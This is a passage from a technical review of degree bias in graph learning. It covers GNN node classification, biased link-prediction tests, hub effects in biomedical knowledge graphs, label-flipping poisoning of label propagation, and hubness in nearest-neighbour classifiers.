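A walk of zero steps always ends where it started, so α₀ = 1. Two one-step walks from a node of degree d pick the same neighbour with probability 1/d, so α₁ = 1/d. With one layer, the bound on R is then proportional to 1/(1 + 1/d), which is 0.67 for degree 2 and 0.99 for degree 100. The bound is thus about one and a half times as large for the hub as for the node with two links.

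The advantage is small because the node's own features enter with full weight, and their noise doesn't shrink as the node gains neighbours. A model that used only the neighbours' average would have a sum of 1/d instead of 1 + 1/d, and R would be 50 times as large for the hub. To turn this into probabilities, we assume that all neighbours share the node's class and that each node's features contribute an average margin of one standard deviation. These figures omit the factor L+1, which allows for noise shared by several layers, because one layer without self-loops has no such noise.

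| Model | R at degree 2 | Error at most | R at degree 100 | Error at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own features and neighbours | 2.67 | 27% | 3.96 | 20% |
| Neighbours only | 2 | 33% | 100 | 1% |

With normally distributed features, the actual error probabilities would be 5.1% and 2.3% in the upper row, and 7.9% and almost zero in the lower row. The GCN is closer to the lower row because its self-loop counts a node's own features as just one more neighbour. Subramonian and colleagues likewise found that self-loops widen the gap in collision probability between hubs and other nodes, and that a separate term for the node's own features narrows it.

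Symmetric normalisation multiplies a node's output by roughly √d, where d is the node's degree, so hubs have larger and more variable outputs. But the mean margin and its standard deviation grow by the same factor, which cancels in R, so hubs keep their advantage.

With more layers, degree is a less reliable guide. In the star with one hub and 99 leaves, this time without self-loops, as in this theorem, two one-step walks from the hub meet with probability 1/99, but two-step walks always meet because they return to the hub. Walks from a leaf always meet at the hub after one step, and meet with probability 1/99 after two. The sum of the meeting probabilities over zero, one and two steps is 2.01 for both the hub and the leaf. A two-layer network gives the leaf the same benefit of averaging as the hub, because the leaf receives the hub's average. Subramonian and colleagues acknowledge that they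 have not proved a general link between degree and collision probability, though the two were strongly related on their data sets.

Subramonian and colleagues also proved less than they state in their summary, where they write that high-degree nodes tend to have a lower probability of misclassification. Their theorem gives hubs a lower upper bound on the error probability than low-degree nodes. But the error probability of low-degree nodes could still be far below their bound, and the researchers note that proving a matching lower bound would require further assumptions about the distribution of the margin. The evidence for degree bias therefore comes from the measurements, and the theorem offers a plausible mechanism for them.

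### The competing explanations

Subramonian and colleagues surveyed 38 papers that cite Tang and colleagues. Together, the papers offer eleven explanations of degree bias, some of which contradict each other, and only three papers have a theory that explicitly links a node's degree to its error. The table lists the eight explanations on which Subramonian and colleagues reached a verdict.

| Explanation | Papers | Verdict |
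|---|---|---|
| Low-degree nodes have too little information in their neighbourhoods, or too much noise | 21 | Supported |
| Hubs dominate training because they have more links | 7 | Supported |
| Hubs gain influence as layers are added | 5 | Doubtful |
| Labelled nodes are more likely to affect the predictions for hubs | 3 | Supported |
| Hubs' representations lie closer to the centre of their class or are easier to separate | 3 | Supported |
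| Hubs have more neighbours of their own class | 2 | Supported |
| The model cannot always tell nodes of different degrees apart | 1 | Doubtful |
| Hubs' representations vary more | 1 | Doubtful |

The most popular explanation corresponds to the collision probability, and those based on labelled neighbours and same-class neighbours correspond to β. Hubs' representations do vary more under symmetric normalisation, as claimed, but for the reason given above this doesn't explain the bias. As for the claim that hubs gain influence with depth, the bias already appeared in three-layer networks.

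To test the theory, Subramonian and colleagues trained three-layer GNNs with mean normalisation, symmetric normalisation and attention on eight graphs, two each of citations, co-authorship, products bought together and Wikipedia pages. They trained each model from ten random starting points. On the six homophilic graphs, test loss was generally lower for high-degree nodes under all three kinds of weighting. They held out 1,000 nodes for testing and 500 for validation and trained on the rest, so about 65% of the nodes in their version of Citeseer had training labels. Degree bias can therefore occur even when labels are plentiful, although scarcity may make it worse.

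In these tests, the quantities in the theorem correlate with both degree and the loss. A hub has more neighbours, more labelled neighbours and, in some graphs, more neighbours of its own class. No experiment here changed one of these while holding the others fixed, so the tests do not separate the causes.

Degree is also a poor guide to accuracy in some graphs. *Exploring Topological Bias in Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks* (2025) examined graphs with several types of node, such as films, actors and directors. In two graphs where links join only nodes of different types, another structural score was much better than degree at identifying which nodes the models classified accurately. The differences in accuracy between nodes shrank as the share of labelled nodes rose, because each node then had a labelled one nearby.

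### Slower training on low-degree nodes

Symmetric normalisation may also slow down learning on low-degree nodes. Subramonian and colleagues prove that in their simplified model with this normalisation, one training step changes the loss on a node of degree d by at most

√d × (a factor for the step size, the current errors and the similarity between its neighbourhood and those of the labelled nodes).

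The bound contains the square root of the node's degree, so, other things equal, it is about seven times as large for a node with 100 links as for a node with two. It also contains the square root of each labelled node's degree, so a labelled hub can shift the loss on other nodes more than an ordinary labelled node can. With mean normalisation, neither square root appears.

With symmetric normalisation, the training loss fell more slowly on the 100 lowest-degree nodes than on the 100 highest-degree nodes in all eight graphs. With mean normalisation or attention, the loss curves for these two groups overlapped on Citeseer for roughly the first 20 passes through the training data. On the homophilic graphs, however, the loss still generally fell faster for hubs under mean normalisation, probably because their larger neighbourhoods overlap more with those of the labelled nodes.

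All the models eventually reached the highest training accuracy that their design allows, often close to 100%. The slower learning therefore matters mainly when training stops early, as it may on very large graphs. This result also casts doubt on the explanation that GNNs do worse on low-degree nodes because they cannot tell nodes of different degrees apart.

### Hubs with neighbours from other classes

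The advantage disappears on chameleon and squirrel, two graphs of Wikipedia pages where the task is to predict how much traffic a page gets. These graphs are heterophilic, meaning that linked pages often have different levels of traffic. High-degree pages have especially mixed neighbourhoods, and the GNNs that Subramonian and colleagues tested did no better on these pages than on others.

A hub loses its advantage over a low-degree node if its neighbours are mixed enough in class. In the two-class model that uses only neighbours, let h be the share of a node's neighbours that belong to its own class. Neighbours from the other class count against the node, so its mean margin is multiplied by 2h−1, and R = d(2h−1)². A node with two neighbours, both of its own class, has R = 2. A hub with 100 neighbours has R = 36 if 80 of them share its class, but only 1.96 if 57 do, so it needs at least 58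 to beat the node with two neighbours.

Below a share of one half, more neighbours can do harm. Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, considers two classes whose average features are r and −r, with noise of standard deviation σ. After averaging over d neighbours, a node of the first class has a signal with

mean (2h−1)r and variance (4h(1−h)r² + σ²)/d.

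The variance comes from the random mix of neighbours' classes and the noise in their features, and both parts shrink as the degree d grows. With r = σ and h = 0.8, a classifier that picks the class by the sign of the signal is wrong about 25% of the time for a node with two neighbours and almost never for a node with 100. With h = 0.4, it is wrong 58% of the time for two neighbours and 92% for 100. Averaging over more neighbours still reduces the noise when h = 0.4, but the mean has the wrong sign, so hubs are misclassified more often than low-degree nodes.

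Bahi's formula comes from a standard random-graph model. Subramonian and colleagues rejected this model for their own analysis because it gives all nodes of a class nearly the same degree in large graphs. This matters little here because the formula takes a node's degree as given.

A classifier trained on a graph where h is 0.4 everywhere could learn to reverse the signal, and hubs would then regain their advantage, with an error of 8% against 42%. So hubs do worse mainly when their neighbourhoods differ from those the model has adapted to. *A Comprehensive Benchmark on Spectral GNNs* (2024) reports evidence for this from models that, like the GCN, come from the theory of filtering signals on graphs. High-degree nodes did at least as well as low-degree nodes on four homophilic graphs, but usually did significantly worse on four heterophilic ones. The benchmark attributes this to the models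 adapting to the low-degree majority at the expense of accuracy on hubs.

Ness, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) tested six GNNs on five data sets in *Disentangling Homophily and Rarity*. Nodes whose neighbours share their class tended to be easier to classify even when such nodes were rare, so being in the minority is not the main difficulty. For nodes with neighbours from other classes, retraining only the last part of the network often recovered the correct answer. This means the information needed to classify them had survived the averaging, but the final step was not using it. The study grouped nodes by homophily and not by degree, so whether this also holds for hubs remains to be tested.

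### Networks whose nodes change over time

In some tasks, hubs are the hardest nodes to predict. *When do neural ordinary differential equations generalize on complex networks?* (Laber, Eliassi-Rad and Klein, 2026) studies models that predict how a value at each node changes over time, such as the probability that a person is infected. In a neural ordinary differential equation, a neural network learns the rate of change, and a numerical solver uses that rate to compute later values. The rate for each node depends on its own state and on an unnormalised sum over its neighbours.

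Laber and colleagues trained such models on simulated data from five systems: an epidemic, a chemical reaction, gene regulation, population growth and brain activity. Each training graph had 64 nodes and an average degree of 10. They tested the models on 100 graphs per setting, with the same average degree and up to 8,192 nodes. When the degrees followed a power law with exponent 3.9, so that hubs were modest, the error barely rose with graph size. When the exponent was 2.1, the error rose considerably for every system except the epidemic, and on the largest graphs it generally increased with a node's degree.

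Their explanation is that a hub's state can lie far outside anything in the training data. In a graph of 64 nodes, no node can have more than 63 links. In the brain model, a node settles at a level proportional to its degree, so a node with 1,000 links settles at about 20 times the level of one with 50. In the models of gene regulation and population growth, the level grows with the square root of the degree, so the factor is about 4.5. An infection probability cannot exceed 1, however many contacts a person has, so few values in the epidemic model fall outside the training data.

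This is compatible with degree bias in classification. A classifier that averages over neighbours keeps its inputs in roughly the same range whatever a node's degree, whereas these models sum over neighbours and predict a quantity. Their training graphs were also far smaller than the test graphs. Guo and colleagues tested the reverse case, treating high-degree nodes as familiar and low-degree nodes as unfamiliar. Even the most stable of their twelve methods lost an average of 6.75 points of accuracy across six graphs. Part of that loss is probably because low-degree nodes are harder to classify anyway.

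Laber and colleagues also hid randomly chosen nodes from the trained models. The models generally tolerated more hidden nodes on graphs with large hubs, although their errors on these graphs were often high to begin with. They suggest the tolerance may arise because activity concentrates on a few hubs, which random removal seldom hits. They did not deliberately hide the hubs.

### What averaging protects

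Averaging protects a hub's own prediction against errors in its neighbours. Some methods depend on this, such as the one in *Graph Attention Network for Node Regression on Random Geometric Graphs* (2026), which removes noise from features by averaging over neighbours. On real graphs, it estimates its coefficients only from high-degree nodes, whose averages are most stable, and uses an ordinary GCN for the low-degree nodes.

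Suppose a model with mean normalisation assigns each node to whichever of two classes dominates among its neighbours' features. If a hub has 100 neighbours, 80 of them from its own class, an attacker has to give 31 of those 80 the features of the other class to change the hub's prediction. For a node with only two neighbours, both from its own class, altering one produces a tie.

If each of the 80 neighbours in the hub's class has one other link, to a node of the same class, the hub supplies half of each neighbour's average. Altering the hub's features instead would then leave all 80 of their predictions tied. The hub's many links make its own prediction hard to change, but they don't protect its neighbours' predictions. Symmetric normalisation discounts the hub, so if each neighbour's other link leads to a node that also has two links, the hub's features would have to change about seven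 times as much to have the same effect.

The bound of Subramonian and colleagues does not cover this kind of failure, because it applies to the error probability of one node at a time and assumes random noise in the features. An attacker's changes are not random. Even with random noise, a bad draw at the hub shifts the averages of all its neighbours in the same direction, so many of them can be misclassified together even if each is individually unlikely to be.

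## Do models that predict missing links favour hubs simply because they are hubs?

Graph-based models also predict missing links. Social networks use link prediction to suggest friends, and drug companies use it to rank the genes that may be involved in a disease. Many of these models rank hubs highly regardless of the query. The standard test does little to expose this, because a score based on degree alone does well on it.

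### Why the usual test rewards degree

To test a model, researchers remove some of a graph's links at random, often 10% or 20%, and give the model the rest. The model then scores the removed links and random pairs of unlinked nodes. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a random removed link scores higher than a random unlinked pair, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

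Links and random pairs of nodes differ in degree from the start, because a random link often leads to a hub, as in the friendship paradox, while a random pair rarely includes one.

In a graph of a million nodes where 1% are hubs with 198 links each and the rest have two links each, the hubs hold half of all link ends. If links are otherwise random, each end of a link is a hub with probability one half. A model that uses only degree could score each pair of nodes by the product of their degrees, a method known as preferential attachment.

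| Pair | Score | Share of removed links | Share of random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hubs | 39,204 | 25% | 0.01% |
| A hub and an ordinary node | 396 | 50% | 1.98% |
| Two ordinary nodes | 4 | 25% | 98.01% |

A removed link that involves a hub scores higher than a random pair about 99% of the time, while a removed link between two ordinary nodes nearly always gets the same score as a random pair. The AUC is 0.87. Yet the method would be of little use for suggesting friends, because it ranks the candidates in the same order for everyone.

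### Real graphs and a corrected test

Aiyappa, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task*, compared 26 methods on 90 graphs. Preferential attachment ranked thirteenth, with an average AUC of 0.83. The researchers then changed how the test draws its unlinked pairs. They listed each node as many times as it has links and drew two entries at random from the list, so that unlinked pairs involve hubs as often as real links do. In the example graph, this change makes the two right-hand columns of the table identical and lowers the AUC to 0.5. On the 90 graphs, it lowered the average AUC for preferential attachment to 0.54.

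The version that Aiyappa and colleagues published in 2025 covers 27 models and 95 networks, and co-author Sadamori Kojaku summarises it in *Degree bias in link prediction*. Under the usual test, preferential attachment scored 0.94 on a citation network covering all of science and 0.99 on a network of drug interactions. The study also tested the models on a more practical task, recommending a few new connections for each node. On about 70% of the networks, more than 60% of the top models in the usual test were not among the best at recommending. The corrected test agreed better with the recommendation task.

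Kojaku also argues that the correction removes only the bias from sampling, so degree-based methods will still do well wherever degree genuinely predicts links. The example graph is a counterexample, because two hubs there are 9,801 times as likely to share a link as two ordinary nodes, yet the corrected test doesn't reward a method for using degree. The correction does preserve any tendency of hubs to link to each other even more often than their degrees imply. A corrected score near 0.5 therefore shows only that a method adds little to degree, which may still predict links well.

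*Link prediction in complex networks via fusing node centrality and local similarity* (Zhang and Zhao, 2026) provides the cleanest replication. Zhang and Zhao used the same eight networks, held-out links and scoring methods throughout, and changed only the unlinked pairs. Preferential attachment had an average AUC of 0.774 against all unlinked pairs, 0.773 against a random sample of them, and 0.508 against a degree-corrected sample. A method that counts shared neighbours, giving less weight to those with many links, fell only from 0.922 to 0.853, so most of its success came from something other than degree. Zhang and Zhao's own method, which adds a bonus for pairs of important nodes, beat the neighbour-counting method by 0.004 in the usual test. It lost by 0.011 in the corrected test, where it came second on all eight networks. An improvement of that size in the usual test may therefore reflect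 only a stronger preference for hubs.

The correction can also leave some of the bias in place. *Quantum-Classical Link Prediction on Dark Web Hyperlink Graphs* (2026) tested preferential attachment on directed links between websites, with 20 random splits of the data. Preferential attachment's AUC was 0.976 when the unlinked pairs were chosen at random and 0.665 after a degree correction. It fell to 0.550 only when the unlinked pairs had the same source degrees as the real links and nearly the same target degrees.

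Testing on future links doesn't remove the bias towards hubs. In *KG-bench*, Wei, Sasi and colleagues (2026) trained GNNs on an early version of a drug database and tested them on drug-disease links added in later versions. Nodes in the real links had a mean degree of 58.2, compared with 14.7 for nodes in the unlinked pairs. A GCN without node features had an AUC of 0.82, while the best model, which used features, had 0.91.

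### How models come to depend on degree

Researchers often train link predictors on the same mix of real links and random pairs, so training can reward the shortcut too. According to Kojaku's summary, all the GNNs in the 2025 study became better at finding communities (densely linked groups of nodes) when trained on degree-corrected pairs instead. This is good evidence that the sampling affects what models learn as well as how they score.

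Model design also matters. In *Networked Inequality*, Subramonian, Sagun and Sun (2024) derived a bias towards preferential attachment in GCNs with symmetric normalisation. The effect appears even with one layer, because this normalisation scales a node's output by roughly the square root of its degree, and many models score a pair by the dot product of the two outputs. Among pairs with positive scores and otherwise similar neighbourhoods, the score is proportional to √(dᵢdⱼ), which is the square root of the preferential attachment score and so ranks the pairs in the same order.

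### Predicting what genes do from how many links they have

Biologists ran into the same problem earlier. They often predict a gene's function from the genes it interacts with, a principle called guilt by association. Predicting that a gene has a function is much like predicting a link between the gene and the function.

Gillis and Pavlidis (2011), in *The Impact of Multifunctional Genes on "Guilt by Association" Analysis*, ranked 9,180 human genes by their number of links in a network of 74,932 interactions. They used that single ranking to predict every function in the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what genes do. Its average AUC was 0.63, where guessing gives 0.5. GeneMANIA, an established method that uses who interacts with whom and already gives less weight to the links of hubs, reached 0.70, so the single ranking achieved about two-thirds of GeneMANIA's gain over guessing. The two methods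 tended to do well on the same functions, with a correlation of 0.95 between their scores.

A similar score does not prove that GeneMANIA relies on degree, so Gillis and Pavlidis also built random networks in which every gene kept its number of links but got random partners. For one function, GeneMANIA had an AUC of 0.78, but about 3.5% of the random networks gave an AUC at least as high. For another, the AUC was 0.67, but fewer than one in a thousand random networks reached it. The function with the lower AUC gave stronger evidence that a gene's partners matter.

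These experiments cannot settle why genes with many links have many known functions. Such genes may have more functions, or biologists may have studied them more, which adds both links and functions to the databases. Gillis and Pavlidis stress that the predictions may still be correct. *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology* (2026) makes a similar point about hubs such as the gene p53, which really is central to whether cells survive. It recommends checking a model against a degree-only baseline, or against networks rewired to preserve every node's degree, before concluding that it uses a shortcut. *The probability of edge existence due to node degree* offers such a baseline for biomedical graphs, based on the probability of a link given only the degrees of its two ends.

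### The same genes for every disease

A knowledge graph contains entities of several types, such as genes, drugs and diseases, and several types of link between them. Bonner, Kirik and colleagues (2021), in *Implications of Topological Imbalance for Representation Learning on Biomedical Knowledge Graphs*, mainly used Hetionet, which has about 47,000 entities and 2.2 million links of 24 types. Their main model, TransE, learns a list of numbers for each entity and each type of link. It scores a possible fact, such as "melanoma is associated with gene X", by

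score = −‖h + r − t‖,

where h stands for the disease, r for the type of link and t for the gene. The fact is plausible when h + r lies close to t.

For all 137 diseases in Hetionet, a gene's score rose strongly with its degree. The pattern also appeared with four other models, in two other biomedical graphs (more weakly in one), and in predictions of drug targets, protein interactions and new uses for drugs. For diseases with few known genes, TransE often scored well-connected genes above genes whose association with the disease was in its training data. When links between genes and diseases were removed and then predicted, the correct gene ranked 301st on average if it had more than 1,000 links, and 4,354th if it had fewer than 200.

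The most extreme case is UBC, a gene involved in breaking down proteins throughout the cell. It has over 9,000 links in Hetionet, nearly ten times as many as any other gene, but only one is to a disease. TransE still ranked UBC among the top 100 genes for every disease. In OpenBioLink, UBC has 5,937 links, and several other genes have about as many. Its rank there for five diseases was between 232 and 3,329, compared with 23 to 82 in Hetionet. The two graphs differ in other ways, so this comparison alone cannot show that degree is the cause.

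A high rank also doesn't prove that a prediction is wrong, since nobody knows all the genes involved in a disease. But UBC would be a poor drug target, because interfering with it would disturb many other processes.

### What spurious links do to an entity's rank

If the number of links matters this much, false links should raise an entity's rank for many queries at once. Bonner and colleagues tested part of this directly. They took TRG, a gene with a single link in the graph, which TransE ranked last for both breast cancer and Fuchs endothelial dystrophy, a rare eye disease. They added random, biologically meaningless links from TRG to entities other than the disease in question and retrained the model, repeating the experiment with ten sets of random links. With enough of these links, TRG moved from last place to among the top candidates for both diseases.

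A likely reason is how often each gene appears in true facts compared with false ones during training. TransE trained on 61 false facts for every true one, made by replacing one of the two entities. If the replacements are random, each entity is used as a replacement about 2,900 times in every pass through the data. TRG therefore appears in about 2,900 false facts for its one true fact, whereas UBC appears in about 31 for each true one. Adding a hundred random links to TRG would lower its ratio to about 59 false facts per true one. The model can therefore learn that facts about TRG are usually false, and that they are much more plausible once TRG has more links, whatever those links mean.

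Bonner and colleagues also rewired UBC's links to random entities of the correct types, and its rank rose for all four diseases they tested. When they removed links at random from the top-ranked new candidate for a disease, its rank fell. Removing only its links to other diseases had little effect. A hub's rank is therefore hard to change by corrupting which entities it links to, but it depends on how many links it has.

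The TRG experiment is strong evidence of cause and effect, because only the added links changed. But it covered one gene, two diseases and one model, and no later study seems to have repeated it with a GNN or measured the effect across all queries. The correlation between degree and score for all 137 diseases suggests that the effect would be widespread. An earlier study of deliberate attacks, *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2019), showed that adding or deleting carefully chosen facts in a knowledge graph can make a particular fact look more or less plausible. Random links require no such care, so ordinary errors could have a similar effect, for example when software misreads scientific papers while extracting links.

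One falsely promoted gene pushes each genuine candidate down by only one place, but it can do so for every disease. Bonner and colleagues cite a project in which experts cut a model's top 600 genes for rheumatoid arthritis down to 55 for laboratory tests. A few falsely promoted genes would waste little of the experts' effort, but many would fill the list with the same names for every disease. The usual test, in which researchers remove links at random and check whether the model predicts them, would not reveal the problem. If the graph contains false links, some of them end up among the correct answers, and the model gets credit for predicting them.

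## What does a mislabelled hub do in label propagation and nearest-neighbour classifiers?

False links can raise one entity's ranking for many queries at once, and a wrong label on a hub can spread just as widely. In label propagation, the wrong label spreads directly, without a training step.

### The reach of one label

With two classes, we can write each known label as +1 or −1 and take the sign of a node's score as its predicted class. Let f be the list of unknown scores and y the list of known labels. The matrix S holds the link weights among unlabelled nodes, R holds the weights between unlabelled and labelled nodes, and D has the degrees of the unlabelled nodes on its diagonal. Each score must equal the average of its neighbours' scores. Multiplying that condition by the degrees gives Df = Sf + Ry, so

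f = Ky, with K = (D − S)⁻¹R.

Kᵢⱼ is the weight of label j in the score of node i. It is also the probability that a random walk from i reaches j before any other labelled node, so each row of K adds up to one. The reach of label j is the sum of column j, which is the label's total weight across all unlabelled nodes. The influence score of a node in a GNN is a similar column sum, except that its walks end after a fixed number of steps instead of at the first labelled node.

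Flipping label j moves the score of node i by 2Kᵢⱼ. If all the other labels that reach i match its true label, the prediction becomes wrong only when Kᵢⱼ is above one half. If the other labels conflict and the score is close to zero, a much smaller weight is enough to make the prediction wrong.

If every node in the earlier star with one hub and 99 leaves belongs to the class +1 but the hub is labelled −1, all 99 leaf predictions are wrong, because a walk from a leaf can only go to the hub and so the hub's weight at every leaf is 1. If some of the leaves also had neighbours with correct labels, the hub's weight at those leaves would be less than 1.

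| Leaves with extra labelled neighbours | Hub's weight at those leaves | Hub's reach | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99 | 99 |
| 40 leaves, one extra each | 1/2 | 79 | 59, plus 40 ties |
| 40 leaves, two extra each | 1/3 | 72.3 | 59 |
| All 99 leaves, two extra each | 1/3 | 33 | 0 |

In the last row, the mislabelled hub still has a reach of 33, but it is outvoted everywhere and causes no errors.

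A correct label helps a leaf less when it is further away. Suppose a leaf is linked to the mislabelled hub and to one unlabelled node, which is linked to a correctly labelled node. The hub is one step from the leaf and the correct label is two steps away, so their weights are 2/3 and 1/3. The leaf's score is −1/3, so its prediction is still wrong.

The effect of label errors also depends on whether the hub itself has a label. If the hub is unlabelled and nine of the leaves have labels, the hub's score is the average of those nine, and the other 90 leaves take the same score. Four wrong labels among the nine leave these predictions correct, but a fifth makes the hub and all 90 unlabelled leaves wrong. Labelling the hub removes this tolerance for errors, because random walks from the 90 leaves then stop at the hub and never reach the nine labelled leaves. One wrong label on the hub then makes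 all 90 wrong.

### Three flipped labels among handwritten digits

Liu, Si and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning*, used this formula to find the labels whose corruption does the most damage. One of their data sets contained 26,014 images of handwritten 1s and 7s. Images have no links of their own, so the researchers linked every pair, with the weight

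exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²),

where x and x′ are the lists of features of the two images and γ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The attacker knew the true labels and the value of γ, and flipped one label at a time, always choosing the flip that raised the error most.

Flipping three labels cut accuracy from 98.46% to 50%. The paper's text does not give the number of labelled images for this result. Its abstract reports that two flips were enough with 50 labelled images, and a later comparison with 1,000 labelled examples mentions five flips for the digits and about 30 for a collection of news texts to reach the same error. When the true labels were hidden and the attacker used the model's own predictions instead, the method chose exactly the same digits to flip.

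Liu and colleagues also tried flipping the labels of the labelled nodes with the highest degree or the highest PageRank, and accuracy fell only a little. This seems to contradict the star graph, where an error did by far the most damage at the hub. They do not explain the result, but the matrix K suggests three reasons.

Every image in this graph links to every other, so Liu and colleagues defined an image's degree as the sum of its link weights instead of the number of its links. With their γ of 0.6, the link between two images has a weight of 0.55 at a squared distance of 1 and 0.0025 at a squared distance of 10. An image's degree therefore depends almost entirely on how many others lie very close to it. A carefully written 1 that resembles many other 1s has a high degree, but if several of its near-copies are also labelled, their labels can outweigh its own.

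Secondly, a labelled node can have a large reach whatever its degree if no other labelled nodes are nearby. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a small group of unlabelled nodes that lies near one labelled node and far from all the others, so flipping that one label changes the predictions for the whole group. In the extreme case, a labelled node with a degree of 1 links into a group of 30 unlabelled nodes with no other label nearby. Its reach is 30, so mislabelling it makes 30 predictions wrong. Mislabelling the hub in the last row of the table, which has a degree of 99, makes none wrong.

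Ranking nodes by degree also ignores whether flipping a label raises or lowers the scores. Suppose 25 images of 1s and 25 of 7s are labelled, and every label has nearly the same weight in every prediction, so that the 1s score +0.05 and the 7s score −0.05. All predictions are correct, but only narrowly. Flipping two 1s lowers every score by 0.08, so the model calls every image a 7 and is right about half the time, as in the abstract's example. Flipping one 1 and one 7 changes nothing, because the two shifts cancel. A ranking by degree can easily pick such a pair, while a search that measures the error after each flip will avoid it.

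The real weights must be uneven, because with 1,000 labels of equal weight and the same margin, the attacker would need 26 flips instead of five. Some labels probably have many times the average weight, so an attacker gains a lot by finding them.

For numerical labels, the formula gives the best attack. If the attacker can change the labels by a fixed total amount (the square root of the sum of squared changes), they shift the predictions most by changing the labels along the top singular vector of K, the combination of labels that K amplifies most. The problem is harder when the attacker also knows the true values of the unlabelled points, and Liu and colleagues solved it with a special algorithm. On a regression data set, a change of size 3 to labels of total size 37.36 raised the typical prediction error from 0.2 to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1.

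### Flipping the labels that dominate their surroundings

Ranking labelled points by how many predictions each one controls works better than ranking them by degree. *Influence-Driven Data Poisoning in Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Classifiers* (Franci, Cordy and colleagues, 2022) approximates this count without computing K. For each unlabelled point, the method compares the direct, one-step influence of all the labelled points. If one labelled point has more than half of the total, it is the major influencer of that unlabelled point. A labelled point's major influence range (MIR) is the number of unlabelled points for which it is the major influencer, and the attack flips the labels with the highest MIR.

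As in the star, a label with more than half of the weight decides the prediction whatever the other labels are. The approximation ignores longer walks, which is reasonable only because every point in a similarity graph links directly to every labelled point. In a sparse graph such as Cora, most papers have no labelled neighbour, so the MIR would miss them.

When γ is large, link weights fall so quickly with distance that the closest labelled point usually outweighs all the others together. A labelled point's MIR is then close to the number of unlabelled points that have it as their nearest labelled point. So this attack does target hubs, but in a different graph, where each unlabelled point links only to its nearest labelled point.

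Franci and colleagues first flipped one label at a time and compared the resulting error with the MIR of the flipped point. Ranking the points by error and by MIR gave almost the same order on the handwritten 1s and 7s, with a Kendall's rank correlation of 0.95 or 0.96. The correlation was weaker on photos of cats and ships (0.41 to 0.43) and on news texts (0.47 to 0.56). They then flipped many labels at once and ran the greedy and probabilistic methods of Liu and colleagues on the same data. The table gives the error rates of label propagation when 5% of the points have labels, and includes only the better of the two older methods in each case.

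| Data | Labelled points | No flips | 5% of labels flipped: MIR | 5%: older method | 20% of labels flipped: MIR | 20%: older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 650 | 1.25% | 16.22% | 5.41% | 43.98% | 19.46% |
| Cats and ships | 500 | 19.12% | 33.62% | 26.15% | 66.29% | 31.90% |
| News texts | 1,012 | 11.66% | 22.22% | 19.66% | 42.37% | 39.85% |

The advantage of MIR is large for the images and small for the texts.

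Predictions on the digits data look much more robust to label flips in this table than in the earlier study. Flipping about 33 of 650 labels by the older methods produced an error of at most 5.41%, whereas Liu and colleagues reported 50% after two to five flips. One likely cause is γ. Liu and colleagues chose it for each data set by validation, while Franci and colleagues kept the default settings of a software library, which also stop the averaging after 30 rounds. Liu and colleagues note that when γ is too large, nodes become isolated and a corrupted label spreads less. The number of flips needed to ruin a model therefore depends partly on how the graph is built, and three flips should not be taken as typical of label propagation.

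The errors can also carry over to classifiers that don't use the graph. Franci and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on the propagated labels and tested them on new data. With 25% of the digits labelled and 20% of those labels flipped, a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) had an error rate of 33.71%, compared with 0.42% without flips.

The same ranking can help choose which labels to check. After flipping 10% of the labels, the researchers corrected the points with the highest MIR, a third as many as they had flipped. With 650 labelled digits, this cut the error from 27.05% to 15.80%, while labelling the same number of additional images cut it only to 24.06%. The test favours this method because the same ranking was used to choose which labels to flip and which to correct. If the errors were accidental and scattered at random, checking the points with the highest MIR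 would remove fewer wrong labels, though probably the most harmful ones.

### Why some points become everybody's neighbour

A nearest-neighbour classifier finds the k training points closest to a new point and predicts the most common class among them, without propagating labels. We can draw this as a graph in which every point links to its k nearest neighbours. Some points receive more links than others, and Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, write N_k(x) for the number of incoming links to x. The average N_k is always k, but when the data have many features, a few points, called hubs, have a very high N_k.

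Hubs form in high-dimensional data because points closer to the centre are, on average, closer to the other points. Suppose 10,000 points have 100 features each, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Few points lie near the centre, because that requires small values in all 100 features. Most lie about 10 from the centre, with a standard deviation of 0.7. For a point at distance r from the centre, the average squared distance to the other points is r² + 100. A typical point is therefore about 14.1 away from the others, and a point two standard deviations closer to the centre, at r = 8.6, is about 13.2 away.

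A 7% difference matters in 100 dimensions because all distances are similar, and even the fifth nearest neighbour of a typical point is more than 11 away. By a rough calculation, the more central point is among the five nearest neighbours of about 30 others, while the typical point is among those of only one or two. In three dimensions, the nearest neighbours are so close that only a point's immediate surroundings matter, and being central brings no advantage.

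Radovanović and colleagues proved that, for normally distributed data, this gap in average distance keeps growing with the number of dimensions once that number is large enough. In simulations, the rank correlation between a point's distance from the centre and its N₅ was −0.05 in three dimensions and −0.87 in 100. The skewness of N₅, which is zero for a symmetric distribution and large when a few values are extremely high, rose from 0.12 to 19.2.

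Across 50 real data sets, the skewness of N₁₀ had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of features and 0.80 with the intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of features needed to reproduce the distances between points. The correlation with intrinsic dimension is stronger because many features in real data are redundant. Real data also form clusters, and hubs tend to lie near the centre of their own cluster.

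### Bad hubs

A hub can spread errors even when its own label is correct. Radovanović and colleagues count an occurrence each time a point is among another point's k nearest neighbours. The occurrence is bad if the two points have different labels, and a bad hub is a point with many bad occurrences. With k = 10, bad occurrences made up 1.4% of all occurrences in a set of handwritten digits, 39.8% in a set of film reviews and 80.4% in a set with 29 classes.

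High dimension mainly affects which points the bad occurrences belong to, and does not raise their overall share. In low dimensions they are spread over many points, but in high dimensions they gather on the same few hubs that collect most of the good ones. Across the 50 data sets, the share of bad occurrences had a rank correlation of only −0.08 with the skewness of N₁₀, but a correlation of 0.85 with how much clusters mix points of different classes.

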